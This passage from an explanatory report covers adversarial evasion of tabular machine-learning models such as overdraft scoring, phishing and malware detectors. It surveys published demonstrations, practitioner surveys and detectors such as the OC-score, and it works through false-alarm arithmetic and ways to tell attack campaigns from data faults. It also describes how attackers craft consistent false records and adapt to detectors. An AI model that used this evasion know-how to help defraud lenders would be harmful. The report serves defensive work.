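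The official severity score of 3.7 out of 10 reflects a small loss of confidentiality and no effect on integrity. It therefore covers the leaked scores but not the evasion that could follow, even though the record lists delivering malicious email as the attacker's goal. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the flaw as "Incorrect Comparison" instead of CWE-1039, the category for inputs constructed to mislead a model. A search for CWE-1039 would miss this case. Neither MITRE's record nor Proofpoint's response mentions criminals using the method.

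### An overdraft model at a Luxembourg bank

*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of a model that BGL BNP Paribas had developed to approve or refuse overdrafts. The model is a random forest of 500 trees, and the system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Staff review refusals and can overrule them, but the system grants approvals automatically. A false record that is approved therefore avoids human review, and the bank may discover the mistake only when the customer fails to repay.

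Each request has 46 features, and the researchers let the attacker change 16 of them. The other 30 include totals computed from past data. The researchers took requests that the model had correctly refused and looked for altered versions that it would approve. Three existing attacks misled the model in 17 to 80 per cent of cases, but every altered record broke the bank's rules.

They then designed CoEvA2, a forerunner of the MOEVA algorithm described earlier. It has the same three goals and a fourth, to request as much money as possible. It found a valid record that misled the model for 17.2 per cent of 4,000 refused requests, and one that was also worth more than 1,000 currency units for 8.45 per cent. Without the fourth goal, it found valid misleading records for 18.79 per cent, but none was worth more than 1,000 units. Counting only valid records that misled the model would therefore have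 made the version without the fourth goal look slightly better.

An ordinary customer could not carry out this search, which the researchers ran on the bank's own server with access to the model's probabilities. The search evaluated 40 candidates in each of 10,000 generations, or about 400,000 per request, and took about 24 days in total. The study is strong evidence that valid false records existed for a real bank's model, but not that anyone had submitted one.

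Ghamizi and colleagues retrained the model on 4,000 of the false records, correctly labelled. CoEvA2 then found no valid attack from 4,000 new starting requests. But the retrained model was tested only against the attack used in its training, and the TabPFNv2 results showed how misleading such a test can be. Ghamizi and colleagues also suggest running both models and treating any overdraft that only the original approves as a likely attack. If attacks are rare, most such disagreements will probably involve honest customers near the threshold.

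In a later doctoral thesis, Simonetto applied further defences to a BGL BNP Paribas use case and examined when to retrain the model, given that a bank must wait to learn whether customers repay.

### How criminals evade detectors

The Cylance, Proofpoint and overdraft cases were all demonstrations by researchers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for criminals using the optimised attacks that researchers study. They found none in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The database also accepts reports that don't involve criminals, and now includes Skylight's own post about Cylance.

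They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. Most differed from everything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades. The *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website has screenshots of 100 evasive pages, and Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* summarises a related talk about 11 tactics phishers use.

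The sample included only pages close to the detector's decision boundary. A highly effective attack would make a page look clearly harmless, so the experts would never see it. The data show that old tricks can still confuse a modern detector, but they do not rule out more sophisticated attacks. The researchers answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

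More recent papers often cite this work without adding field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its statement that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network-intrusion detectors. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that attackers could instead make random changes and keep whichever work best, which would be less efficient than using gradients but requires no knowledge of them.

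#### Several layers of defence

An attack that misleads the model may still fail. PromptRiskDB describes phishing sites that evaded a model for detecting imitations of known brands, but other parts of the detection system caught them. It reproduces the case from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Facebook's spam detection, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, also has several layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from each attempt. However, a second model helps less if attackers can defeat each model separately. Miao et al. (2023) found that an older evasion technique still worked on one of the two classifiers in Google's phishing detector, so stopping those pages depended on the other.

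#### What an attack costs

In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608. But the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution, and the winner was the last. Both relied on their own expertise in phishing. Whether the winner's attack was cheaper depends on how much its extra time was worth. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences and found that only three gave a cost in money, and none of those estimates included human labour.

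AI agents could reduce that labour by proposing and testing changes automatically, so competition and phishing data from 2021 and 2022 may not reflect current attacks. An agent would still have to submit its attempts to the target, unless it could test them on a copy, as Skylight did.

### What practitioners report

Surveys can uncover attacks that nobody has made public. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked 139 people who work with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their systems, and three described an evasion attack. Their answers are evidence that such attacks occur outside research, but not a basis for estimating how often. Even if the sample had been random, the share of practitioners who have seen an evasion attack could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 6 per cent.

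The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Only 5 per cent of participants, about seven people, worked in finance or insurance. The survey counted the people who had seen attacks, so it does not show how many attacks each person saw. Grosse and colleagues also found that participants confused attacks with ordinary failures, which could make the count too high or too low.

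*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports from interviews that practitioners at 28 organisations lacked the tools to protect their models and to detect and respond to attacks. Some organisations will have improved since then, but low numbers of reported attacks from that period may partly reflect poor detection.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about who could access their models and data. Outsiders generally either could query the model and see its outputs or had no access at all. Research on attackers without inside knowledge often assumed far more queries than companies allow. Evasion was still possible at some companies, and some published attacks need few queries.

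### Why operators rarely publish

The public record is small. When Trend Micro, a security company, announced its contribution to ATLAS, the catalogue had accepted only 31 case studies since 2020. Some are demonstrations, like the Proofpoint case, and others involve attacks other than evasion, such as Trend Micro's case of poisoning through compromised software. Cunningham (2026), of MITRE, reports that ATLAS has since added more cases and that MITRE has released a framework for describing fraudsters' tactics. A shared vocabulary may make it easier for companies to exchange reports if they are willing to do so.

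Banks have good reasons to keep such details secret. Ghamizi and colleagues had signed a confidentiality agreement, so they used invented examples instead of the overdraft model's real features. Publishing the real ones would have shown attackers which fields to change. A bank also has less need to warn others than Cylance did, because no outside customers have to patch its in-house model. Disclosure may damage a company's reputation or expose a weakness it has not yet fixed.

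Companies that sell fraud detection publish research mostly on methods. For example, Melo et al. (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, use card-fraud data to test a method meant to help fraud models withstand attacks without frequent, expensive retraining. Such experiments can help an operator choose a defence, but they do not measure how often fraudsters attack.

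An operator may also be unable to tell that an attack took place. If someone gets a loan by stating a false income and does not repay it, the default looks like any other. Even after discovering the false income, the lender may not know whether the applicant was trying to exploit the model or just exaggerating.

Published cases can establish that an attack is possible, how it works and which conditions it requires. They cannot give its frequency, because the number of published cases depends on several unknown shares:

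published cases = attacks × share noticed × share recognised as attacks × share published

One published case could result from 1,000 attacks or from 100. If operators notice 10 per cent of 1,000 attacks, recognise 20 per cent of those as attacks and publish 5 per cent of the ones they recognise, one case becomes public. The same happens with 100 attacks if the shares are 50, 50 and 4 per cent. A lender could better estimate how many of its own applications are attacks by checking a random sample against payslips or other outside evidence. The sample would have to include approved applications, since successful attacks would be among them.

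## Experiments on detecting a suspicious single record

To detect such attempts, a lender can test each application as it arrives. Fixed rules are the simplest tests, because they need no training and their results are easy to explain. Statistical detectors can find some records that pass the rules, but they also flag honest applicants with unusual records.

### Fixed rules

For the loan application in the earlier examples, the rules might run in this order:

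```
income and payments are numbers                  else reject
income and payments are finite                   else reject
income >= 0 and payments >= 0                    else reject
income > 0                                       else send to a person
income <= highest income in the training data    else flag
|stored ratio - payments / income| <= 0.005      else flag
```

Each line is a condition the application must meet to continue, so NaN fails the second rule and never reaches the comparisons below it. The zero-income rule has to come before the division. The tolerance of 0.005 allows for the lender rounding the ratio to two decimal places.

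Suppose the highest monthly income in the training data is 20,000, and payments are 1,125 throughout.

| Stated income | Stored ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "nan" | 0.50 | Reject |
| −2,250 | 0.50 | Reject |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | Two flags: income above the training maximum, and a ratio that should be 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 (recomputed) | One flag: income above the training maximum |
| 6,100 | 0.50 | One flag: a ratio that should be 0.18 |
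| 3,340 | 0.34 (recomputed) | Pass |

The lender rejects an application that breaks any of the first three rules, since no genuine application can break them and an honest applicant can correct the entry. If a record breaks one of the last two, the lender keeps it, flags the broken rule and asks for a payslip or a manual review. Automatic rejection here would turn away genuine applicants who earn more than anyone in the training data, or whose stored ratio is wrong because the bureau updated their payments after the lender calculated it. A detailed rejection message would also help an attacker find the rule and correct the record.

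Recomputation works wherever software derives one field from others. Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain*, use the example of body mass index, which depends on height and weight. A patient who weighs 80 kg and is 1.80 m tall has an index of 24.7, so a record that lists 31 is wrong or has been altered. Some contradictions are clear without a formula. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe an impossible web-page record in which 100 per cent of the links are empty and 20 per cent lead to other sites.

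#### Data-validation tools

Companies can run many of these rules with existing software. TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library from Google, checks data against a schema that lists each field's expected type and permitted values. The schema can set a minimum and maximum and forbid NaN and infinity. But it mostly describes fields one at a time, so an operator would normally have to write the ratio rule separately.

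Deequ, an open-source library from Amazon, lets an operator write rules as tests for a whole table, including rules that relate columns, and choose what share of the rows must comply. If the threshold is 99.9 per cent, a single contradictory application among 100,000 passes unnoticed, because 99.999 per cent of the rows still comply. To catch single records, the operator has to require full compliance or inspect the results row by row. Both tools were built mainly to find faults in large batches of data. Their developers' published evaluations cover scale, running time and data quality, but include no detection rate for crafted records.

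### Statistical detectors

The stated income of 3,340 passes every rule because the record is consistent and its values are ordinary. Statistical detectors instead measure how unusual a record is as a whole, but the common ones each miss different kinds of suspicious records.

#### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance, which showed earlier how odd a pair of values can be, has this formula for a record x and a training average μ:

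D(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. With two standardised features z₁ and z₂ and a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

With the means and standard deviations from the earlier example and a correlation of −0.8 between income and ratio, the distances are:

| Income | Ratio | Description | D |
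|---|---|---|---|
| 2,250 | 0.50 | Honest | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 | Extreme and contradictory | 110 |
| 6,100 | 0.50 | Contradictory, ordinary values | 6.4 |
| 3,340 | 0.34 | False but consistent | 0.9 |
| 3,000 | 0.30 | Contradictory: payments of 1,125 give 0.375 | 0 |

If the two features follow a bell-shaped distribution, a distance limit of 3.03 flags 1 per cent of genuine applications. It also catches the second and third records. The false but consistent record gets a lower distance than the honest one, because its false values make an unusually indebted applicant look closer to the average. The last record is exactly average on both features and gets a distance of 0, although the recomputation rule would flag it. Adding payments as a third feature would help somewhat, but the method accounts only for linear relations and the ratio involves a division.

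Extreme values in the training data can also hide contradictions. If the training data include the single monthly income of about 725,500 from the earlier scaling example, and that borrower's ratio is average, the correlation shrinks to about −0.16. The contradictory record with an income of 6,100 then has a distance of only 2.1 and passes the check.

#### Isolation forests

Each tree in an isolation forest repeatedly splits the data on a random feature, at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. Unusual records tend to end up alone after a few splits, so a short path through the trees indicates an anomaly. Itzhakev and colleagues describe the method as good at finding distant outliers but potentially less sensitive to the subtle inconsistencies of a sophisticated attack.

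The random splits explain why. The standard scikit-learn implementation builds each tree from 256 records and stops each path after at most eight splits. If each split picks one of the 28 features in TabularBench's credit data with equal probability, only about 6 per cent of eight-split paths test both income and the debt-to-income ratio. The other paths can't detect a contradiction between the two. Extreme values are easier to find, but all splits lie inside the training range, so an income of a million gets the same anomaly score as one just above the training maximum.

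*CatBack* (2025) tested whether an isolation forest and DBSCAN, a method that groups nearby records, could find altered records planted in training data to create a hidden trigger. The isolation forest found none of them. DBSCAN's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, never exceeded 0.02. The attack was poisoning, not evasion, but the results show that both methods can fail to distinguish altered tabular records from ordinary ones.

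#### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, usually after compressing it. Its reconstruction error is smaller for records that resemble its training data, so the operator flags records with a large error. An autoencoder can pick up non-linear relations between features that the Mahalanobis distance misses.

The reconstruction error is usually an average over all features, which can hide a small contradiction. If one of 28 standardised features is off by one standard deviation and the network reproduces the rest perfectly, the mean squared error is only 0.036. An ordinary record that the network compresses imperfectly could easily have a larger error. An extreme value can also go undetected. If the network passes income through almost unchanged and extends that pattern linearly, as ReLU networks often do, it may reproduce an income of 100,000 accurately,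 which keeps the error low.

#### Comparison with a second model

An operator can also run a simple reference model alongside the main one and flag records on which their scores differ widely. Suppose the lender uses the logistic model from the earlier examples, with the three-tree model as the reference. Both give the honest applicant a default probability of 0.77. With a false income of 100,000 and the stored ratio, the logistic model gives 8 × 10⁻²³ and the trees give 0.40, so the check would flag the record.

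Comparing the two models again misses the modest lie, because both give a probability just under 0.30 and approve the loan when the income is 3,340 and the ratio is recomputed. The comparison also raises a false alarm for a genuine applicant who earns 15,000 and has a ratio of 0.50, because one model gives 0.004 and the other 0.40. In earlier experiments on transfer attacks, records altered to mislead one model often misled another too, which suggests a further weakness. The comparison is most useful for finding inputs that exploit one model's extrapolation.

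#### Comparison within the predicted class

Itzhakev and colleagues propose comparing a record only with ordinary records that have the same predicted label. If the model predicts that an applicant will repay, the application should resemble those of others predicted to repay. An application showing heavy debt, for example, may be unremarkable among all applications but unusual in this smaller group.

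They apply the idea both to the feature values and to each feature's contribution to the prediction, which they estimate with a method called SHAP. A record may be suspicious if one feature influences an approval far more than it normally does. For a logistic model, an income of 100,000 would clearly fail this test, but the modest lie would probably pass because it changes two features by ordinary amounts.

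### The OC-score

Devos and colleagues use the scoring model's trees as a detector. They hypothesize that a crafted record reaches one of the many combinations of leaves that never occur in the training data, even when its values are close to those of a real record. Most leaves favour one class, so an attacker has to move the record to different leaves in enough trees to reverse the prediction, which can produce a combination that no training record has.

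The list of leaves that a record reaches, one in each tree, is its output configuration (OC). Before deployment, the operator stores the configurations of the training records that the model classified correctly. When a new record x arrives, the method finds the model's predicted label ŷ and compares x only with stored records that have this label:

OC-score(x) = min over stored records r with label ŷ of Σₘ 1[lₘ(x) ≠ lₘ(r)]

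Here lₘ(x) is the leaf that x reaches in tree m, and the bracket equals 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore the number of trees in which x and its closest match reach different leaves. The operator flags x if the score exceeds a chosen limit.

Consider a model with five one-split trees. Three split income at 2,500, 5,000 and 8,000, and two split the ratio at 0.30 and 0.45. H means at or above the split, and L below. The stored approvals are:

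- income 5,500, ratio 0.20: H H L, L L
- income 9,000, ratio 0.15: H H H, L L
- income 3,500, ratio 0.40: H L L, H L

Suppose the model approves these four new applications:

| Income | Ratio | Leaves | OC-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,100 | 0.50 (stored) | H H L, H H | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.50 (stored) | H H H, H H | 2 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 (recomputed) | H H H, L L | 0 |
| 3,340 | 0.34 (recomputed) | H L L, H L | 0 |

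The method responds to the two contradictory records because no approved borrower combines a high income with such a high ratio. It gives the third record a score of 0 because the trees send 100,000 and 9,000 to the same leaves. The flat response that keeps tree ensembles stable also makes the OC-score insensitive to extreme values, so an operator still needs the range check.

#### How well it worked

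The 2022 study used eight datasets: phoneme (speech sounds), spambase (email), covtype (forest cover), higgs (particle physics), ijcnn1 (a competition dataset), webspam, and two pairs of image classes, mnist2v4 and fmnist2v4. The peer-reviewed version, *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* by Devos, Perini and colleagues, replaced phoneme and spambase with calhouse (house prices) and electricity data. None of the datasets covers loans or payments.

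For each round of the later study, the researchers trained a model on unaltered data and created 2,000 adversarial records with four attacks. Two attacks looked for the smallest change that reversed the prediction, and the other two produced more confident mistakes. The researchers mixed these records with 2,000 ordinary ones and compared the OC-score with four other detectors:

- Ambiguity, 1 − |2p − 1|, is high when the model's probability p is close to 0.5.
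- The isolation forest works as described above.
- Local outlier factor (LOF) checks whether a record lies in a sparser region than its neighbours.
- ML-LOO sets each feature to zero in turn and measures how much the resulting changes in the prediction vary.

The measure is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random adversarial record as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. Chance is 0.5. The results for XGBoost were:

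| Dataset | OC-score | Ambiguity | Isolation forest | LOF | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calhouse | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| electricity | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| covtype | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| higgs | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| ijcnn1 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| mnist2v4 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| fmnist2v4 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
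| webspam | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The OC-score also did well on random forests (0.91 to 1.00) and on GROOT, a forest trained to resist attacks (0.85 to 0.99). The isolation forest was close to chance on XGBoost, which fits its expected weakness on subtle changes. It and LOF both did better on GROOT, where an attacker has to make larger changes, which are more likely to produce outliers in the ordinary sense.

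Ambiguity was the best detector for XGBoost when the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, with an average AUC of 0.98. When the attack was designed to cause a confident mistake, the AUC for ambiguity fell to 0.63, while the OC-score reached 0.97. On the phoneme data in the 2022 study, ambiguity averaged 0.017 for ordinary records and 0.008 for the most heavily altered ones. A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person would have missed the most confident mistakes.

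The 2022 study also compared adversarial changes with random changes of the same size to the same number of features. Adversarial changes usually moved a record to many more new leaves. This is useful for separating attacks from data errors, though a real error such as a misplaced decimal point may be much larger than the random changes in the test. The difference was also smaller on datasets with few features.

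Devos and colleagues prove that the average OC-score is higher for adversarial records, but the proof assumes that these records reach unusual configurations. That assumption is most of what an operator would want to establish, so the real support comes from the experiments, which mainly concern small changes. For XGBoost in the 2022 study, the median size of the smallest successful change ranged from 0.0014 to 0.032 of a feature's full range. On the unfiltered Lending Club range, raising monthly income from 2,250 to 3,340 is a change of only about 0.0015, even though it is large for a lender.

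#### Time and storage

In the 2022 study, computing an OC-score took from 0.002 milliseconds on the two smallest datasets to 0.97 milliseconds on covtype, the largest. On covtype, LOF took 7.2 milliseconds and needed 55 minutes of preparation, while the OC-score needed about 4 seconds of preparation. Isolation forests took at most 0.14 milliseconds per record.

The OC-score takes longer to compute as the number of trees and stored records grows. In the 2023 version, the researchers kept only a tenth of the stored records for covtype, which cut the time by 97 per cent and hardly affected detection. Even the full version is fast enough for a loan application.

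### Later comparisons

In *Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani of Linköping University tested the OC-score on systems that detect network intrusions. With the OC-score as a defence, accuracy was 0.97 and 0.98 on two datasets but only 0.50 and 0.56 on the other two. Their own method, Iceman, reached at least 0.98 on all four and was 5 to 115 times faster.

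Iceman computes in advance where small changes to training records would reverse the model's prediction, and flags new records in or near those regions. It used VoTE, the verification software that the researchers also used to create the test attacks. This may have favoured Iceman, because the regions it computed could cover much the same changes that the attacks made.

The OC-score was far more accurate in the team's next study, *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani. On messages from a 2019 Ford car, a dataset used in both studies, its accuracy rose from 0.56 with a random forest of 25 trees to 1.000 with 254 trees. More trees allow finer comparisons between configurations, which may explain the improvement. But the researchers also changed how they generated the attacks, so the cause can't be determined from these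 two studies. An operator with a small ensemble should test the method before relying on it.

The second study replaces the search through stored records with an autoencoder that learns the usual configurations. This system, Maverick, took under 0.08 milliseconds per message, whereas the OC-score took 6.3 milliseconds on the Ford data and 31.5 on data from another car. The difference matters in a car, where messages can arrive every 0.11 milliseconds, but much less for a lender. Maverick's accuracy was 1.000 and 0.999 on the two datasets. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani call their method mathematically equivalent to the OC-score, but their proof covers only their distance measure and doesn't show that the autoencoder can reproduce the results of the search.

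Braun, Cohen and Rokach (2025), in *Adversarial evasion attacks detection for tree-based ensembles*, also use the structure of the trees to represent records in a new way, and report significantly better detection than earlier methods. *Adversarial attacks detection method for tabular data* (2025) covers more types of data. It tested a detector on 22 tabular datasets with four models each, and reports a balanced accuracy above 0.94 for both known and unknown attacks.

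### Why most alerts may be false

In many of these tests, half the records are adversarial. The share is probably far smaller in a live system, so a smaller share of alerts would be correct. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications, 50 of them adversarial, and uses a detector that catches 90 per cent of adversarial records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. The detector would flag 45 adversarial applications and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 4 per cent of its alerts would be correct.

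- Real alerts: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,950 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are real: 45 / 1,045 ≈ 4 per cent

With equal numbers of crafted and harmless records, the same detector would be right in 99 per cent of its alerts. In general, if π is the share of crafted records, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

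| False-positive rate | False alarms | Real alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 45 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 45 | 82% |

The false-positive rate would have to be about 0.045 per cent for half the alerts to be real. Few studies use enough ordinary records to measure a rate that low. At that rate, 2,000 ordinary records would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so a test of that size could easily find none even if the true rate were twice as high.

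Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of ordinary records that a detector correctly passes. The detector tested on 22 datasets missed 2 to 10 per cent of attacks, so a balanced accuracy of 0.94 would imply a false-positive rate of 2 to 10 per cent, or between 2,000 and 10,000 false alarms in this example. Maverick had an average false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent on the second car's data. At that rate, a detector that caught all 50 crafted records would also produce about 100 false alarms.

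In 2022, Devos and colleagues found that the OC-score's AUC remained fairly stable with up to ten ordinary records for each adversarial one. But AUC measures only how well a detector ranks records, so even if it stays stable, false alarms can outnumber real ones when there are 2,000 ordinary records for each adversarial one. Devos and colleagues also acknowledge that choosing a limit for the score may be difficult in practice.

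A lender can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors to agree. If each detector catches 90 per cent of crafted records and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, the pair produces about 40 real alerts and 10 false ones. Their errors are unlikely to be independent, because a genuine applicant with an exceptional income may trigger both. If the second detector also flags a tenth of the first one's false alarms, about 100 false alerts remain and only 29 per cent of all alerts are real.

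A detector can be worth using even if few of its alerts are real. If a manual review costs 20 and stopping a crafted loan saves 5,000, reviewing all 1,045 flagged applications costs 20,900 and could save up to 225,000. The savings depend on whether the reviewer can recognise a crafted application, for instance by checking a payslip. Automatic refusal would be much harder to justify, since it would turn away about 1,000 honest applicants to stop 45 attackers. Patterns across many records can also help show which alerts belong together.

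### Attackers who adapt

Attackers can avoid many checks by submitting ordinary, consistent values. The experiments with realistic constraints found many such records, and the income of 3,340 gets past every detector in the lending examples. Itzhakev and colleagues automate part of the work by using a regression model. When an attack changes one feature, the model predicts matching values for the features that depend on it. The resulting record may not satisfy an exact formula, but it may still pass a statistical detector.

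Checks make an attack harder when a rule compares a field the applicant controls with one they don't. An applicant who raises their income after the lender has stored the ratio triggers a flag, and may then need a forged payslip. But someone who states 3,340 on the first form creates no contradiction, so the checks don't make their attack any harder. Rules based only on the applicant's own statements mainly stop errors and careless attacks, and limit how extreme a false record can be.

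Attackers may also learn about the detector. The four attacks in the 2023 OC-score study target the scoring model and are not designed to keep the OC-score low, so the results apply to an attacker who does not know about the detector or ignores it. Devos and colleagues accept that better defences will probably lead to better attacks. In image research, detectors that looked strong have often failed once attackers took them into account.

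Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani identify two other risks for Maverick. An attacker could corrupt the records from which the detector learns what is normal, so they recommend tracking where those records come from. An attacker who gains administrative access could also interfere with the detector's internal workings. To test resistance to informed attackers, an operator can set the alert limit using ordinary applications, then have a separate team attack the model and the detector together.

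## Telling a campaign from data errors and drift

An income of 100,000 on a loan application may be an attack, or the applicant may have typed 1,000.00 without the decimal point. The record is the same in both cases, so testing it alone cannot establish the cause. An operator can learn more from who sent the surrounding records, when they arrived and what they have in common. A campaign is a set of related inputs that one person or group sends to manipulate a model. It usually leaves different traces from a typing error or a broken data feed, although some overlap.

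### Traces of ordinary faults

Different people make typing errors on different days, usually in one field, and many correct the mistake at the next attempt. A unit change affects everyone who uses the same form or feed. If a partner's new software puts annual income in the monthly field, every income from that partner is 12 times too high, and an applicant who earns 2,250 a month appears to earn 27,000.

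Some systems store a placeholder such as 999 when a value does not exist. In a field for months since the last missed payment, 999 may mean that the customer has never missed one. A model that treats it as an ordinary number scores the customer as if the last missed payment was 83 years ago. If the supplier later changes the code from 999 to 0, the same customers appear to have missed a payment this month.

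A broken upstream feed may send blanks, zeros or yesterday's values in every field it supplies. A less obvious fault matches each applicant with someone else's bureau record. Each value is still plausible and each field keeps its overall distribution, but the fields contradict each other.

New customer groups and seasonal changes cause drift, in which the records are unusual but true. A lender that starts serving students will see applicants with lower incomes, and card payments rise in December, but payments divided by income still equals the recorded payment-to-income ratio. If unusual values become more common but failures of consistency rules like this one do not, the likely causes are drift or an attacker whose false records are consistent. If both become more common, a fault or a careless attack is more likely.

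| Cause | Source | Timing | Fields affected | Change in score | Similarity between records | Later outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing error | Unrelated people | Scattered | Usually one typed field | Either direction | Only the error and its correction | As the corrected record predicts |
| Unit change | One form, feed or partner | Starts with a software release | One field, wrong by a constant factor | Same direction for nearly everyone | Same factor, different people | As the corrected record predicts |
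| Placeholder | One system | Whenever a value is missing | One field, always the same value | Depends on how the model reads the code | Identical in that field only | As the corrected record predicts |
| Broken feed | Everyone who depends on the feed | Sudden start and end | All fields from the feed | Either direction | Often identical in the affected fields | As the corrected record predicts |
| New customer group | One product or sales channel | Starts with a launch | Many fields, consistent with each other | Either direction | Loose resemblance | May differ from predictions, as the model has little experience |
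| Seasonal change | Most customers | Repeats every week or year | Amounts and dates | Often small | No more than usual | Similar to the same season before |
| Campaign | One account, or several with links | Bursts, often with each request following an answer | Mostly fields the sender controls | Towards the result the sender wants | Near-copies with a few fields varied | Often worse than the score predicted |

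No single column is enough to tell a campaign from a data error or drift. For example, the annual-income fault improves nearly everyone's score, as an attacker would want, and the affected borrowers will default more often than their scores predicted. The lender has to rescore them with the correct income before it can draw a conclusion from the defaults. Data on defaults also arrives months later, and only for approved applicants.

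### Two bursts of rule failures

Suppose 0.2 per cent of records normally fail a consistency rule. One day an account sends 400 requests and 40 of them fail, compared with an expected 0.8. If each record failed independently at the usual rate, the probability of 40 or more failures would be about 10⁻⁵³. On the same day, a partner company installs new software and all 300 of its records fail, compared with an expected 0.6. Under the same assumption, the probability of 300 failures would be 0.002³⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸¹⁰.

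Chance cannot explain either burst, and the one caused by the software fault is by far the more extreme. The calculation only rejects the assumption that records fail independently at 0.2 per cent. That assumption is false in both an attack and a fault, so a smaller probability is not stronger evidence of an attack.

The test is still useful for choosing what to investigate if the limit allows for the number of accounts. Among 10,000 accounts that each send 400 requests, about 14 would have five or more failures by chance, but the expected number with eight or more is only 0.02. Some accounts serve customers with messier paperwork, so the operator should also compare each account with its own history.

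Further facts can separate the two cases:

| Fact to check | Account with 40 failures | Partner with 300 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No change in any software | Minutes after the installation |
| Size of the error | Varies from record to record | Stored ratio always 100 times the recomputed one |
| People described | 12 applicants, with many versions of each | 300 different applicants |
| Fields that change | Stated income, while bureau payments stay the same | Only the ratio |
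| Effect on the score | Predicted risk falls from one version to the next | Predicted risk rises for nearly everyone |
| Known test record | Passes | Fails with the new software and passes with the old |

The partner's software now sends 50 per cent as 50 instead of 0.50. In the logistic model from the earlier examples, this makes default look certain, which neither the partner nor its customers would want. The test record is the most direct evidence of a data error because it reproduces the fault without any customer's involvement. Some of the 300 records could still be false applications, so the lender should divide the ratios by 100 and run the rule again.

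An investigator can combine such facts by multiplying odds:

odds of attack against fault = prior odds × P(fact 1 | attack) / P(fact 1 | fault) × P(fact 2 | attack) / P(fact 2 | fault) × …

Suppose earlier investigations found 20 faults for every attack, so the odds of an attack start at 1 to 20. If predicted risk falls across versions of an application in 60 per cent of attacks and 3 per cent of faults, seeing it fall multiplies the odds by 20 and makes them even. If the changes are confined to fields the applicant controls in 90 per cent of attacks and 30 per cent of faults, seeing that as well raises the odds to 3 to 1, a 75 per cent probability of attack. These percentages are invented, and few operators have enough confirmed attacks to estimate real ones. The calculation also assumes that the two observations are independent among attacks and among faults.

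### Drift that depends on the model

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, give three marks that distinguish adversarial drift:

- It changes only the malicious class. Fraudulent applications start to look different while honest ones stay the same.
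- It depends on the deployed model, because the attacker learns how that model behaves before trying to evade it.
- It aims to defeat that model, so it matters only if the model's performance drops.

A change in measurement units lacks the first mark because it alters honest applications too. A recession lacks the second because people would lose their jobs whichever model the lender used. But an operator cannot observe any of the marks directly in incoming data. For example, checking whether only the malicious class has changed requires knowing which records are malicious.

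#### A hidden second model

Sethi and Kantardzic use the second mark to design a detector called Predict-Detect. It ranks the features by how well they predict the outcome, then assigns them alternately to two models. The prediction model makes all the decisions. The detection model learns to predict the same outcome from the other features, but outsiders never see its output, so an attacker who probes the system learns only how to mislead the prediction model.

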